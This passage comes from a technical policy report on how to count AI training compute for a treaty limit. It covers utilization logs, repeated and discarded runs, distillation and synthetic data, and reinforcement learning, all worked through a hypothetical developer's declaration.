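In tests on thousands of matrix multiplications of known size, the method's raw readings were usually one or two percentage points too high. The main cause was that chips process matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill the incomplete ones with zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this padding increased the number of operations by 2–3% on average and by about 9% at most. After correction, at least 95% of the readings in every format were within two points of the true value.

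Results from real training runs are less clear. Across groups of jobs with 768 chips or more, the average gap between the counters and the reported MFU ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, or 2–12% of the reported value. Some of that gap may come from faulty formulas or recomputation rather than the counters. Even so, the method seems much better at detecting a twofold error than at determining whether a declaration is 3% too low. The counters also count the operations used to recompute activations, and the developer again needs the model's design to subtract them.

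Another option is to time some training steps under controlled conditions. The procedure in *EvoSkillRec* runs 30 warm-up steps and counts the operations in one step with a profiler. It then times 150 steps in three groups, using the slowest chip's time, and rejects the result if utilization varies by more than 5% between groups. If the variation were exactly 5%, the average of the three groups would have a standard uncertainty of 2.9%. A reviewer could use the timings to check the developer's claimed training speed, and the profiler's count to check the formula.

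A short test on healthy machines will usually be faster than the real training run. After each restart, Beam typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, which is the main reason its average utilization was 18% rather than 21%. Using the steady 21% for the whole run would overstate total compute by 17%.

Energy use is also independent of the formula, but power draw is expected to follow model FLOP utilization (MFU) only when arithmetic, not memory, limits speed.

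### Averaging over a run

Weighting by chip-hours matters even when the number of chips stays the same. Suppose the hypothetical run reached 43% utilization for its first 23 days and 26% for the last five, when the developer trained on long documents. The weighted average is 40%, which gives 7.8×10^24 FLOP. The simple average of the two phases is 34.5%, which gives 6.8×10^24, while using 43% throughout gives 8.4×10^24. Periods in which the chips generate text, as in reinforcement learning, need a separate figure because utilization is usually much lower.

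Some tools exclude idle time when calculating utilization. For Google's chips, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, divides the operations by the time the chips were actively computing. If the chips were active for 80% of the run, a reported utilization of 50% corresponds to 40% over all the chip-hours billed.

Variation in speed adds no uncertainty to the average if the log covers every minute, but it does if the developer has only a sample. Suppose the developer kept one reading a minute for 14 of the 28 days, spread over both phases in proportion to their length. That makes 20,160 readings, with a standard deviation of four percentage points within each phase. Dividing this by the square root of the number of readings gives a standard uncertainty of 0.03 points, which is far too small.

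The readings should not be treated as independent, because a slow machine or a bad setting can affect utilization for hours, so one low reading is likely to be followed by many more. A simple remedy is to average the readings for each day and treat each day as one observation. If the daily averages have a standard deviation of three points around the average for their phase, dividing by √14 for the 14 days gives a standard error of 0.8 points, or 2% of the 40% utilization. The 20,160 readings then carry about as much information as 25 independent ones.

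The developer should repeat this with two-day blocks. If the uncertainty grows noticeably, the disturbances last longer than a day and the blocks need to be even longer. The 0.8 points are slightly cautious, since only the unlogged half of the run is in doubt. None of this helps if the missing days were unusual, for example because logging failed whenever the cluster had problems.

### Good logs and assumed values

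Suppose the developer adds another 1.5% because it isn't sure that the log and the chip-hours treat pauses in the same way. Combined with the 2% from sampling, this gives a standard uncertainty of 2.5%, or 0.2×10^24 FLOP. With good logs, 2–3% seems realistic, but this covers only the training speed. The number of operations per token has its own uncertainty. If the utilization is an MFU, that uncertainty affects the hardware-based estimate as well as the architecture-based one.

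Without logs, someone has to assume a value for utilization. Treating Epoch AI's 30–50% range as a uniform distribution gives a mean of 40% with a standard uncertainty of 5.8 percentage points. That is 14% of the estimate, or 1.1×10^24 FLOP, which is more than the gap between the declared total and the limit. With the 20–60% range, the standard uncertainty is 29% of the estimate, or 2.3×10^24 FLOP.

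Even these intervals hold only if the run was typical of the period the ranges come from. Beam's 18% utilization lies outside both, and an outsider who assumed 40% would have overestimated its pre-training compute by a factor of 2.2.

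## Failed, restarted and discarded runs

Not every operation that the chips carry out ends up in the finished model. The hypothetical developer lists 0.2×10^24 FLOP for work it repeated after failures, which is more than a fifth of the gap to the limit. A developer can lose time or operations in four ways:

- **Idle time:** a fault stops the run and the chips wait. This adds chip-hours but no operations.
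- **Repeated steps:** the run resumes from its last saved state, and the chips redo everything since then.
- **Abandoned stretches:** training becomes unstable, so the developer goes back to an earlier state and continues differently, for example by skipping some data.
- **Discarded runs:** the developer trains a whole branch or trial model whose parameters never reach the final model.

### How much work a failure repeats

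A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to resume training, including the parameters and the position in the data. One pre-training checkpoint of Reflection's model Beam took up 7.7 terabytes, and Reflection saved one every 250 steps. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, explains that a checkpoint is hard to write within a single training step and that saving too often slows training.

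If a failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, it destroys half an interval of work on average:

repeated operations = failures per day × days × half the checkpoint interval × cluster throughput

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, the hypothetical cluster of 8,192 H100s, with eight chips in each of its 1,024 servers, would have about 66 interruptions in 28 days. Meta's newer system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or every 33 minutes. With that interval, the cluster would repeat an average of 17 minutes of work after each interruption, or 18 hours in total. At 3.2×10^18 FLOP/s for the whole cluster, the repeated work would use 0.21×10^24 FLOP, close to the declared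 figure.

Restart delays also add chip-hours, but no training operations. If each of the 66 restarts took ten minutes, the delays would total 11 hours, or 90,000 chip-hours. As with other idle time, applying a utilization measured only during training to these chip-hours would overstate the compute, here by 0.13×10^24 FLOP.

The formula only works if failures are much less frequent than checkpoints. Meta's data show a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, and an ordinary restart takes up to ten of those minutes. A run that saved a checkpoint every 33 minutes would therefore rarely reach the next one.

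The formula also assumes that failures come at random. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a 375-billion-parameter model whose training error kept jumping near step 200,520. The monitoring software resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, repeating roughly 20 steps each time, or about 800 in all. If checkpoints were 500 steps apart, as the step numbers suggest, the formula would give 10,000 steps.

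A developer with a complete log doesn't need the formula. It can count the steps the chips executed and subtract the steps in the final run. The difference is the repeated and abandoned work, as long as the developer allows for changes in batch size. If the developer got its 20 trillion training tokens by adding up every batch in the log, including those the chips processed twice, the 7.6×10^24 FLOP for pre-training already includes the repeated work, and adding it again would double-count it.

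### Interruptions in large runs

In the best-known older case, Meta's Llama 3, training was interrupted about every three hours over 54 days, according to *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on checkpointing software. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures at this rate reduced utilization by only 1%. That estimate seems optimistic for other runs, because with a failure every three hours, repeated steps alone exceed 1% of the work unless checkpoints are less than about four minutes apart.

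Newer reports cover a wide range:

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 95–97% |
| Meta, ordinary restarts | 100,000 | every 18 minutes | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, new recovery system | 98,000 | – | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | several per hour | 93.4%, including repeated steps |
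| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 20 days | 77%, excluding repeated steps |

The percentages aren't comparable, because "productive" has no fixed meaning. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks. Excluding those steps lowers the figure to about 89%. Meta's 44% subtracts only the restart delay, so excluding repeated steps would lower it further.

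Google's 4.5% is the most useful public figure for a declaration, because it measures repeated work directly. Google attributes the replays and rollbacks to interventions to debug the model, which suggests that hardware failures may no longer be the main cause of repeated work. When some of Google's chips failed, the rest carried on at about 97% of normal throughput, and an interruption delayed training by only tens of seconds. Google replayed 0.25% of steps because it suspected that a chip had silently corrupted the data, and only 6% of those replays revealed a real hardware fault. A developer that estimated its repeated work from hardware failures alone could therefore miss most of it.

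It is unclear how much of Beam's lost time was downtime and how much was spent repeating steps. Reflection lost at least 3.3 days, in addition to the 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes. At the median of 9.7 minutes each, the 103 restarts account for only 0.7 days. The other 2.6 days must be a mix of repeated steps and longer outages, including power faults that took down the entire fleet. If all 2.6 days were spent repeating steps, the chips did about 15% more work than the final model reflects. The true figure is probably much lower, but *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't give it.

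Failure rates also vary too much between clusters to estimate one cluster's rate from another's. Beam had almost three times as many recoveries per chip per day as Meta had interruptions. At Beam's rate, the hypothetical run would have repeated 0.6×10^24 FLOP, two thirds of the gap to the limit. Rates can be even higher on cheap rented machines that the cloud company may take back at any time. *GoCkpt* mentions a cluster of 64 such machines with 127 training failures in a day.

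New recovery methods can reduce or increase repeated work. Meta's system divides the chips into 10–20 groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group later copies the current state from a healthy one instead of returning to an old checkpoint. This nearly eliminates repeated steps. *SPARe* (2026) proposes having groups duplicate parts of each other's work so that training can continue when some fail. In simulations with a lot of duplication, training took two to three times the normal computation. If a treaty counted the duplicates, a developer using this method might have to declare twice as much computation for the same model.

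### Abandoned stretches

When training becomes unstable, the model's error suddenly jumps. Small jumps often pass on their own. For larger ones, the developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the jump. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, had roughly 20 jumps, and that its developers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that had set off the jump. That makes at least 2,000 abandoned steps.

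In *K2-Horizon*, training normally resumed from the latest checkpoint after a jump, but went back to an earlier one in 40 cases, 29 of them in the first phase. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of jumps in an earlier model's training came in the first 40% of the run. A developer that has lost its early logs and extrapolates from the later ones would therefore tend to underestimate the abandoned work.

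*K2-V2* also describes how its developers separated discarded work from retained work. They traced the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model and treated everything outside it as discarded. A treaty body could ask for an equivalent chain from other developers.

### What the rules say

| | Frontier Model Forum; Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
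| Idle time | no operations | no operations | no operations |
| Repeated steps | probably excluded | unsettled | counted |
| Abandoned stretches | excluded | unsettled | counted |
| Discarded runs | excluded | excluded if only people learned from them | counted |

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't count discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues regard such work as a contribution to the field, and count only the final training run. Neither rule mentions steps repeated after a crash, but the original computation of those steps, lost in the crash, is also work on a discarded version.

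The European Commission exempts exploratory research but doesn't expressly deal with repeated steps, and its guidelines could support either counting or excluding a step lost in a crash. Under the guidelines, developers should count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in the model, and the lost step did update parameters, though only in a copy that no longer exists. But the general test is whether the work contributed to the model's capabilities, and the lost step didn't. Excluding it seems better, since the Commission also exempts recomputed activations. The question will rarely matter in practice because the Commission allows a 30% error margin.

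Casper and colleagues would count all of this compute. Their best argument is that developers sometimes train several models with different settings and keep the one that performs best. The developer discards the rejected models' parameters, but the final model is better because there were several to choose from. The Forum's reasoning does not account for this.

The choice of rule matters most for experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on final runs of released models with their total spending on research and development compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they made up 12.3% and 22.6% over later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

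These are shares of spending, and experiments generally use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If experiments were half as efficient, the companies' total research and development compute was still about 2.7 to 5.7 times that of their final runs. The same ratios would raise the hypothetical model's 9.1×10^24 FLOP to roughly 25 to 52×10^24. The calculation is crude, partly because the declared figure already includes some synthetic data. But a rule that counts all experiments would clearly put the model over the limit, so the parties can't set the limit before choosing the rule.

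### Wording for a treaty

**Idle time** needs only a sentence saying that the total consists of operations performed, and that chip-hours and utilization must cover the same period.

The treaty could count **repeated steps** by default and let developers subtract those that a restart log documents. Two developers with identical models would then declare the same total even if one had a less reliable cluster. The log would have to show the checkpoint, step numbers and data for each restart, so that nobody could pass off additional training as a repeat. Deliberately duplicated work could follow the same rule.

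Abandoned stretches of training should probably count, along with the stretches that replaced them. A developer decides to roll back after seeing results, so it could try several continuations and keep the best. Reviewers would struggle to tell this apart from a real attempt to rescue a failing run. Counting both usually adds little to the declared total, since most rollbacks are short.

A treaty needs more detailed wording for **discarded runs**. Suppose the hypothetical developer had trained two versions of the model on the last two trillion tokens, the long documents, and kept the better one. Training the rejected version on those tokens would have taken 0.9×10^24 FLOP, enough to bring the total to the limit. A treaty could count the compute for such full-scale alternatives toward the selected model's total, but exempt small experiments up to a cap. The cap would have to apply to the experiments'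 combined compute, because a hundred runs at 1% of the limit add up to the limit.

The developer of a discarded model may still have its parameters and could later resume training or release it. The treaty should therefore count each discarded model's training compute as its own total and apply the limit to that total, whether or not the compute also counts toward another model.

### The repeated-work line of the example

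The hypothetical developer's 0.2×10^24 FLOP has a standard uncertainty of 50%, which is more than chance alone would explain. If the developer knew that exactly 66 failures had occurred at random moments, the uncertainty would be only about 7%, because long and short losses largely cancel out.

The uncertainty comes from missing records. Suppose the surviving logs document 0.03×10^24 FLOP of repeated steps, and the engineers think the true figure could be as high as 0.37×10^24, about what Google's 4.5% would imply for this run. Treating all values between the two as equally likely gives the declared 0.2×10^24 FLOP, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1×10^24, or a ninth of the gap to the limit.

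If the treaty excludes repeated steps, the total falls from 9.1×10^24 to 8.9×10^24 FLOP. Both totals are below the limit, so an unclear rule on this point wouldn't by itself change the result. The exclusion would also remove this line's uncertainty from the architecture-based estimate, provided the token count covers only the retained steps. But the hardware-based estimate of 7.8×10^24 includes everything the chips did in those 28 days, so the developer would have to subtract the 0.2×10^24 for repeated steps, and the uncertainty of 0.1×10^24 would remain.

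## Data generation and distillation

The hypothetical developer declares 0.4×10^24 FLOP for generating synthetic data with an older model to train the new one. Some rules exclude this computation, while others count both it and the older model's training, which would raise the declared total to nearly three times the limit.

### How one model teaches another

*SERA* (2026), a paper on coding models, describes a common way to produce programming exercises. A script takes software that passes all its tests and inserts a bug. A model writes a description of the problem, and a strong model, the teacher, tries to fix the bug. If the tests pass again, the developer keeps the record of the attempt and trains a smaller model, the student, on it. Failed attempts also use compute, even though the developer doesn't train the student on them.

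*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines distillation as data generation by a stronger model (the teacher) whose abilities the developer wants to transfer to another model (the student). The student can copy the teacher's text or match its probabilities. At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, for example 70% for "cat", 20% for "dog" and 5% for "horse". A student that copies text is trained only on the token the teacher picked, while one that matches probabilities (also called soft labels) also learns how likely "dog" and "horse" were.

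The teacher model has to generate text one token at a time, and the developer may discard much of the output. However, the teacher can compute probabilities for an existing text in a single forward pass.

In a third method, the student writes text and the teacher scores each token. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports that training a student this way took about 16 chip-hours, not counting the work of preparing the teacher.

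Developers now use generated data at every scale. In a 2025 newsletter post written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI put data generation for Microsoft's phi-4, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher, at about 25% of the model's pre-training compute, and called this a relatively extreme case. Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. For Kimi K2, other models generated practice environments with tools, tasks and grading criteria. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a very small model trained on a few million documents written by at least four teacher models, which its developers chose according to the difficulty of the task. An outsider would need the number of tokens to calculate the compute used to generate those documents, and a few million documents could contain one billion tokens or thirty billion.

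### Three costs

The total compute behind a distilled model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N_T × D_T + 2 × N_T × D_R + 6 × N_S × D_S

The first term is for training the teacher, the second is for running it, and the third is for training the student. N_T and N_S are the active parameter counts of the teacher and student. D_T is the number of tokens the teacher trained on, D_R is the number it processed for the student, and D_S is the number the student trained on.

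*Distillation Scaling Laws* uses a version of this sum in which either teacher term can be left out. A developer that already has a teacher can leave out the compute used to train it, and one that stores the teacher's probabilities for many students can leave out the compute used to run it. Each choice can make sense for planning a project, but a treaty needs a single rule for which terms to count.

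*Distillation Scaling Laws* finds that, for a student with at least 10 billion parameters and a total budget of at least 10^25 FLOP, it is best to divide the compute equally among training the teacher, running the teacher to produce the student's training targets, and training the student. A declaration that counted only the student's training would then cover a third of the total. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments used at most 12.6 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens.

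*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) measured the electricity used at each stage of distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher used about 11 kWh, whether it generated text or supplied probabilities. Training the student used about 5 kWh for a 1-billion-parameter model and 29–30 kWh for a 13-billion-parameter model. The teacher therefore accounted for about two thirds of the combined energy with the smaller student and just over a quarter with the larger one. These shares show how much a figure for the student alone can miss, although they measure energy rather than operations.

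If the hypothetical developer had trained the student to match a teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training, a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would have had to process all 20 trillion tokens, using 8×10^24 FLOP. That is slightly more than the 7.6×10^24 FLOP for training the student on them.

### Estimating the cost of running the teacher

The basic estimate is two operations per active parameter for each token:

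running the teacher ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The count of tokens processed includes the prompts, because reading a token usually takes about as many operations as writing one. (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses half as many parameters for reading, is an exception.) If the teacher rewrites long documents and its prompts are three times as long as its answers, counting only the answers gives a quarter of the true figure. The developer can leave out any part of a prompt that the server stored from an earlier request and did not process again.

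Long contexts increase the compute spent on attention, though generating a token takes only a third of the attention compute of training on one because there is no backward pass. For a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, 100 layers, a width of 12,288 and full attention, attention adds about 5% to generation compute at 8,000 tokens and 20% at 32,000.

Discarded samples can matter far more. A developer that keeps 10 answers out of 100 may assume that the teacher generated ten times as many tokens as were kept. But if the rejected answers were twice as long on average, the teacher generated 19 times as many. The developer may also have deleted long passages of reasoning from the answers it kept. If another model graded the answers, it had to process them all, which takes two operations per grader parameter for each token.

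Chip-hours are a poor substitute for token counts here, because the training run's utilization would overstate the compute.

### What the rules count

All three rule sets in the table count the student's own training. They differ on the teacher.

| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | excluded | excluded if the teacher no longer changes | counted, unless another developer released it openly |
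| Running it to write private data | counted, including discarded samples | excluded | counted |
| Running it to supply probabilities | probably counted, under the general rule | counted | counted |
| Generated data that is public | excluded | excluded | excluded, unless the developer released it recently |

The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the best 10. Compute used for failed data generation experiments doesn't count if the developer discards the results.

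The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Read literally, the exemption applies no matter who published the data, so the hypothetical developer could put its generated data online and reduce its total from 9.1×10^24 to 8.7×10^24 FLOP without changing the model. Casper and colleagues suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, which would close this loophole.

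Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate reusable data, even if the data is private, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They argue that such data keeps its value for other models, so generating it is more like compiling a dataset than training a model. They also want to treat companies that generate data the same as companies that buy it. However, they do count the compute a teacher model uses to produce soft labels, because they consider those labels tied to one student's training.

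The distinction between writing text and supplying probabilities is weak. A teacher's probabilities for a fixed text are the same whichever student learns from them, and developers can store them. Lambert and Luccioni calculated the savings from sharing one stored set among several students. The labels depend on the student's current state only when the student writes the text. The distinction would also let developers declare less compute by switching techniques. A teacher that writes a trillion tokens would add nothing to the declaration, while the same teacher reading a trillion tokens to supply probabilities would add 0.4×10^24 FLOP.

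Epoch AI objects that counting only the student's run ignores the compute that largely determines what the student can learn. It cites, among other examples, DistilBERT, an early distilled model that used 3% of its teacher's training compute and kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities. Epoch AI's own estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data generation, so they can be lower than a declaration under the Commission's rule. Casper and colleagues propose the broadest count, which would include the teacher's training and any outputs the developer buys.

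Lawyers can read the Commission's guidelines differently on whether a parent model's compute counts toward a distilled model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) counts it, although the annex to the guidelines lists the training of a parent model among the exemptions.

### One teacher, many students

A teacher model may serve dozens of student models as well as paying customers, so its training compute is hard to divide among them. Erben and colleagues argue that even full transparency wouldn't solve this.

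Equal shares lead to odd results, even though they look fair. Suppose the hypothetical developer's teacher took 18×10^24 FLOP to train. Divided among ten students, that adds 1.8×10^24 to each and puts the new model over the limit. With twenty students, the share is 0.9×10^24 and the new model's total exactly equals the limit. Whether the first student was lawful would depend on how many others came later, and a developer could lower the share by training a few tiny, unneeded students.

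Counting the teacher's training compute in full for every student would avoid having to divide it among them, and the Commission already treats inherited weights this way. But a small student trained with 10^22 FLOP would then exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP whenever its teacher did, even if the student's abilities were limited.

A better rule might leave out the teacher's training compute if the teacher complies with the limit. *SERA* describes a student's performance as largely bounded by its teacher's, so a limit on teachers also restrains their students. The restraint isn't strict, because some students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* outperformed their teachers. Teachers that predate the treaty and exceed the limit are a harder case, because their students could acquire abilities that new models aren't supposed to have. A treaty could list such models and require permission to use them as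 teachers.

### Inputs with missing information

**Purchased outputs.** Developers often buy data through an interface to a model whose size the seller keeps secret, so they know the price but not the compute used to generate the data. *SERA*, for example, gives a price of about $0.52 for each programming exercise and attempted solution produced with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7.

If the invoice lists the number of tokens, the buyer can estimate the compute by assuming a wide range for the model's size. For 100 billion tokens and between 20 and 500 billion active parameters, the compute is between 0.004×10^24 and 0.1×10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is a ninth of the hypothetical developer's gap to the limit, so even a 25-fold uncertainty in the model's size may not matter much.

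A buyer without token counts can estimate the compute from the price, as Casper and colleagues suggest. A million exercises at $0.52 each cost $520,000. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, this pays for 260,000 chip-hours, or 0.93×10^24 FLOP at the chip's full 16-bit speed, which would use up the whole gap. At 10% utilization, the same chip-hours would provide only 0.09×10^24 FLOP. The price therefore gives a loose upper bound on the compute, or none if the seller charges less than its costs.

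Two records would remove most of the doubt: an invoice showing the number of tokens read and written, and a statement from the seller giving the maximum number of operations its model needs per token. The seller could send the statement to the treaty body in confidence, so the buyer would not learn the model's size.

If four models learned from the same generated data, each developer could declare the full 0.4×10^24 FLOP or a quarter of it. The difference, 0.3×10^24 FLOP, is a third of the gap. The counting rule has to settle which figure applies, so the developer should report both totals until the treaty body decides. Counting the full amount for each model seems preferable because that figure doesn't change if more models use the data later.

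Lambert and Luccioni recommend publishing stored teacher outputs with a register of how they were made, including the energy used. Under a treaty, the same register could also record the number of operations used to make them and list every model trained on the data.

**Datasets without generation records.** Erben and colleagues point out that the number of samples a developer rejected can't be determined from the kept text alone, because one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best 1% of 100 or more. Suppose a dataset has 50 billion tokens and the largest plausible teacher had 200 billion active parameters. Running that teacher would have taken 0.02×10^24 FLOP if the developer kept everything, 0.2×10^24 if it kept a tenth, and 2×10^24 if it kept a hundredth. The last figure is more than twice the gap.

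If the teacher and the filter still exist, the developer can run them on a few thousand new prompts and measure the share of outputs that passes. If several teachers contributed, the developer can get an upper bound by assuming that the one with the most active parameters generated all the data. That isn't always possible. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers that Erben and colleagues mention, used 17 models, many of them closed.

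The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) would help a little, because it requires developers to name any model on the market that they used to generate training data and to describe any others. But they don't have to say how much text each model wrote, and they can report the total amount of text in broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A count of all tokens read and written in each generation job, kept with the name of the model, would settle most of these cases, and the server can produce it automatically.

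### The synthetic-data line of the example

The hypothetical developer's teacher model has 200 billion active parameters and generated 1 trillion tokens, half of which the developer kept. Generating the full trillion took 2 × (200×10^9) × (1×10^12) = 0.4×10^24 FLOP. The pre-training line already includes the compute for training the student on the 500 billion kept tokens, because they are part of its 20 trillion pre-training tokens.

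The line has a standard uncertainty of 40%, or 0.16×10^24 FLOP. The kept tokens are still on disk, but the developer deleted the rejected ones without counting them. The engineers think between zero and 1 trillion tokens were rejected. If every value in that range is treated as equally likely, the estimated total of kept and rejected tokens is 1 trillion, with a standard uncertainty of 29%.

The operations per token are also uncertain. Prompts, attention and grading would raise the figure, but it would be lower if a smaller version of the teacher wrote some of the easier answers, as it may have. The engineers expect these effects to roughly cancel and assign a standard uncertainty of 28% to what remains. The two entries together give a standard uncertainty of 40%.

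If the developer trained the teacher on 15 trillion tokens before the treaty, the training took 6 × (200×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 18×10^24 FLOP. The table shows the model's total under different rules, with the other lines of the declaration unchanged.

| What the rule counts (hypothetical) | Total, in 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| No data generation | 8.7 |
| Generation of the kept tokens only | 8.9 |
| Generation of all tokens, as declared | 9.1 |
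| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 10.9 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 27.1 |

Better records of the generation job could change the total by a few tenths at most. Counting the teacher's training in full is enough to put the model over the treaty threshold, unless the estimate of 18×10^24 FLOP for that training is about 20 times too high.

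## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The last line of the hypothetical declaration, 0.9×10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, covers both text generation and training. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so the developer needs to count generated tokens and training tokens separately.

### Operations in each stage

Supervised fine-tuning takes 6 × N × D operations, as in pre-training. D should include the prompts. Developers usually train the model to reproduce only the answers, but the forward and backward passes still process the prompts. Fine-tuning the hypothetical developer's model on 10 billion tokens would take 0.004×10^24 FLOP, too little to change the rounded total.

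Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own scored attempts at tasks, known as rollouts. The compute is roughly

C ≈ 2 × N × D_gen + 6 × N × D_train + 2 × N_ref × D_ref + 2 × N_score × D_score

D_gen is the number of tokens the model generates, and D_train is the number it trains on. The third term covers a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy that keeps the new model from drifting too far, and the fourth covers a model that scores the rollouts. These two terms belong in the total only if the counting rule includes them. Erben and colleagues use part of this sum for one stage of Tülu 405B's training, with six operations per parameter for training and two for the frozen copy.

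D_gen and D_train can differ a lot. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the developer may discard them all because they don't show which behaviour is better. The developer may also reuse rollouts for several updates, in which case D_train includes every pass.

The hypothetical model has 60 billion active parameters. It generated 3 trillion tokens and trained on half of them once, with a program as the scorer and no reference model:

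- **Generation:** 2 × (60×10^9) × (3×10^12) = 0.36×10^24 FLOP
- **Updates:** 6 × (60×10^9) × (1.5×10^12) = 0.54×10^24 FLOP

Applying only the pre-training formula to the 1.5 trillion tokens would miss 40% of the total. Assuming that the model trained on everything it generated would give 1.44×10^24, 60% too high.

Models that use tools also process a lot of text they didn't generate. If a coding agent generates 2,000 tokens of commands and gets back 20,000 tokens of error messages and file contents, a log of generated tokens would cover only 9% of what the model processed. If the server doesn't keep its intermediate results between commands, it also has to process the whole history again after each command.

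Longer rollouts also increase the attention term. For the hypothetical model, attention adds about 3% to the formula's result at 5,000 tokens per rollout and 22% at 32,000.

### Why pre-training utilization doesn't carry over

A chip has to load the model's parameters from memory for every token it generates, and does little arithmetic with them unless it processes many rollouts at once. Chips can also sit idle while an agent waits for a tool, such as a program that tests its code. If the developer updates the model only after every rollout in a batch has finished, a few very long ones can delay the whole batch.

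The table shows how this could look for the hypothetical developer's H100 chips.

| Activity (hypothetical) | Chip-hours | Utilization | Compute, in 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2.0 million | 5% | 0.36 |
| Updating the model | 0.43 million | 35% | 0.54 |
| **Both** | **2.43 million** | **10%** | **0.90** |
| Both, at pre-training utilization | 2.43 million | 40% | 3.5 |

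Generation accounts for 40% of the operations but 82% of the chip-hours. Applying the 40% utilization from pre-training to all the chip-hours would raise the declared total to 11.7×10^24 FLOP and falsely indicate a breach of the treaty threshold.

Published assumptions about utilization are too imprecise to replace measurements. To estimate what companies spend on training, Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilization for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the main text of their article gives 5–20%, but the appendix gives 1–10%. With the chip-hours in the table, the main-text range yields 0.4–1.7×10^24 FLOP and the appendix range 0.1–0.9×10^24 FLOP. The main-text range is wider than the gap between the hypothetical declaration and the limit.

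A declaration should have separate lines for generation and updates, each with its own token count, chip-hours and number format. If the same chips alternate between the two and the log doesn't separate the time spent on each, token counts are a better basis for the estimate than chip-hours.

### From 1% to most of the total

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took 3.5×10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training. Their estimate assumes 9,000 training steps, with 16,000 examples per step and 1,000 tokens per example. The 16,000 is a guess based on the batch size in pre-training. If the real batches were a tenth as large, the share would be about 0.1%.

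For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total compute. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for a sister model, R1-Zero, took 20% of the *pre-training* compute, or 17% of the two combined. Scher and colleagues put pre-training of the base model at about 3×10^24 FLOP. On that figure, the first estimate gives 0.75×10^24 FLOP and the second 0.6×10^24 FLOP, so a quoted "20%" is ambiguous unless it specifies total or pre-training compute.

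Both models are now old. In 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems step by step, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon make up most of total training compute. That pace couldn't last long, because one more tenfold increase from R1-Zero's level would bring reinforcement learning to twice the pre-training compute. Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that such increases had been possible only because developers started from a very low base. He estimated that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves a model as much as using 100 times as much compute when it answers questions.

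Developers also need suitable tasks and a lot of testing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* gives this as the main reason OpenAI didn't post-train a smaller model enough to match GPT-4.5's training compute.

Some developers have nevertheless gone far beyond 20%. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the finished model's compute came from the base (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). For Composer 2.5, which has the same base, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. If both figures are right, Cursor's own training compute nearly doubled between the two versions, from about 3 to 5.7 times that of the base.

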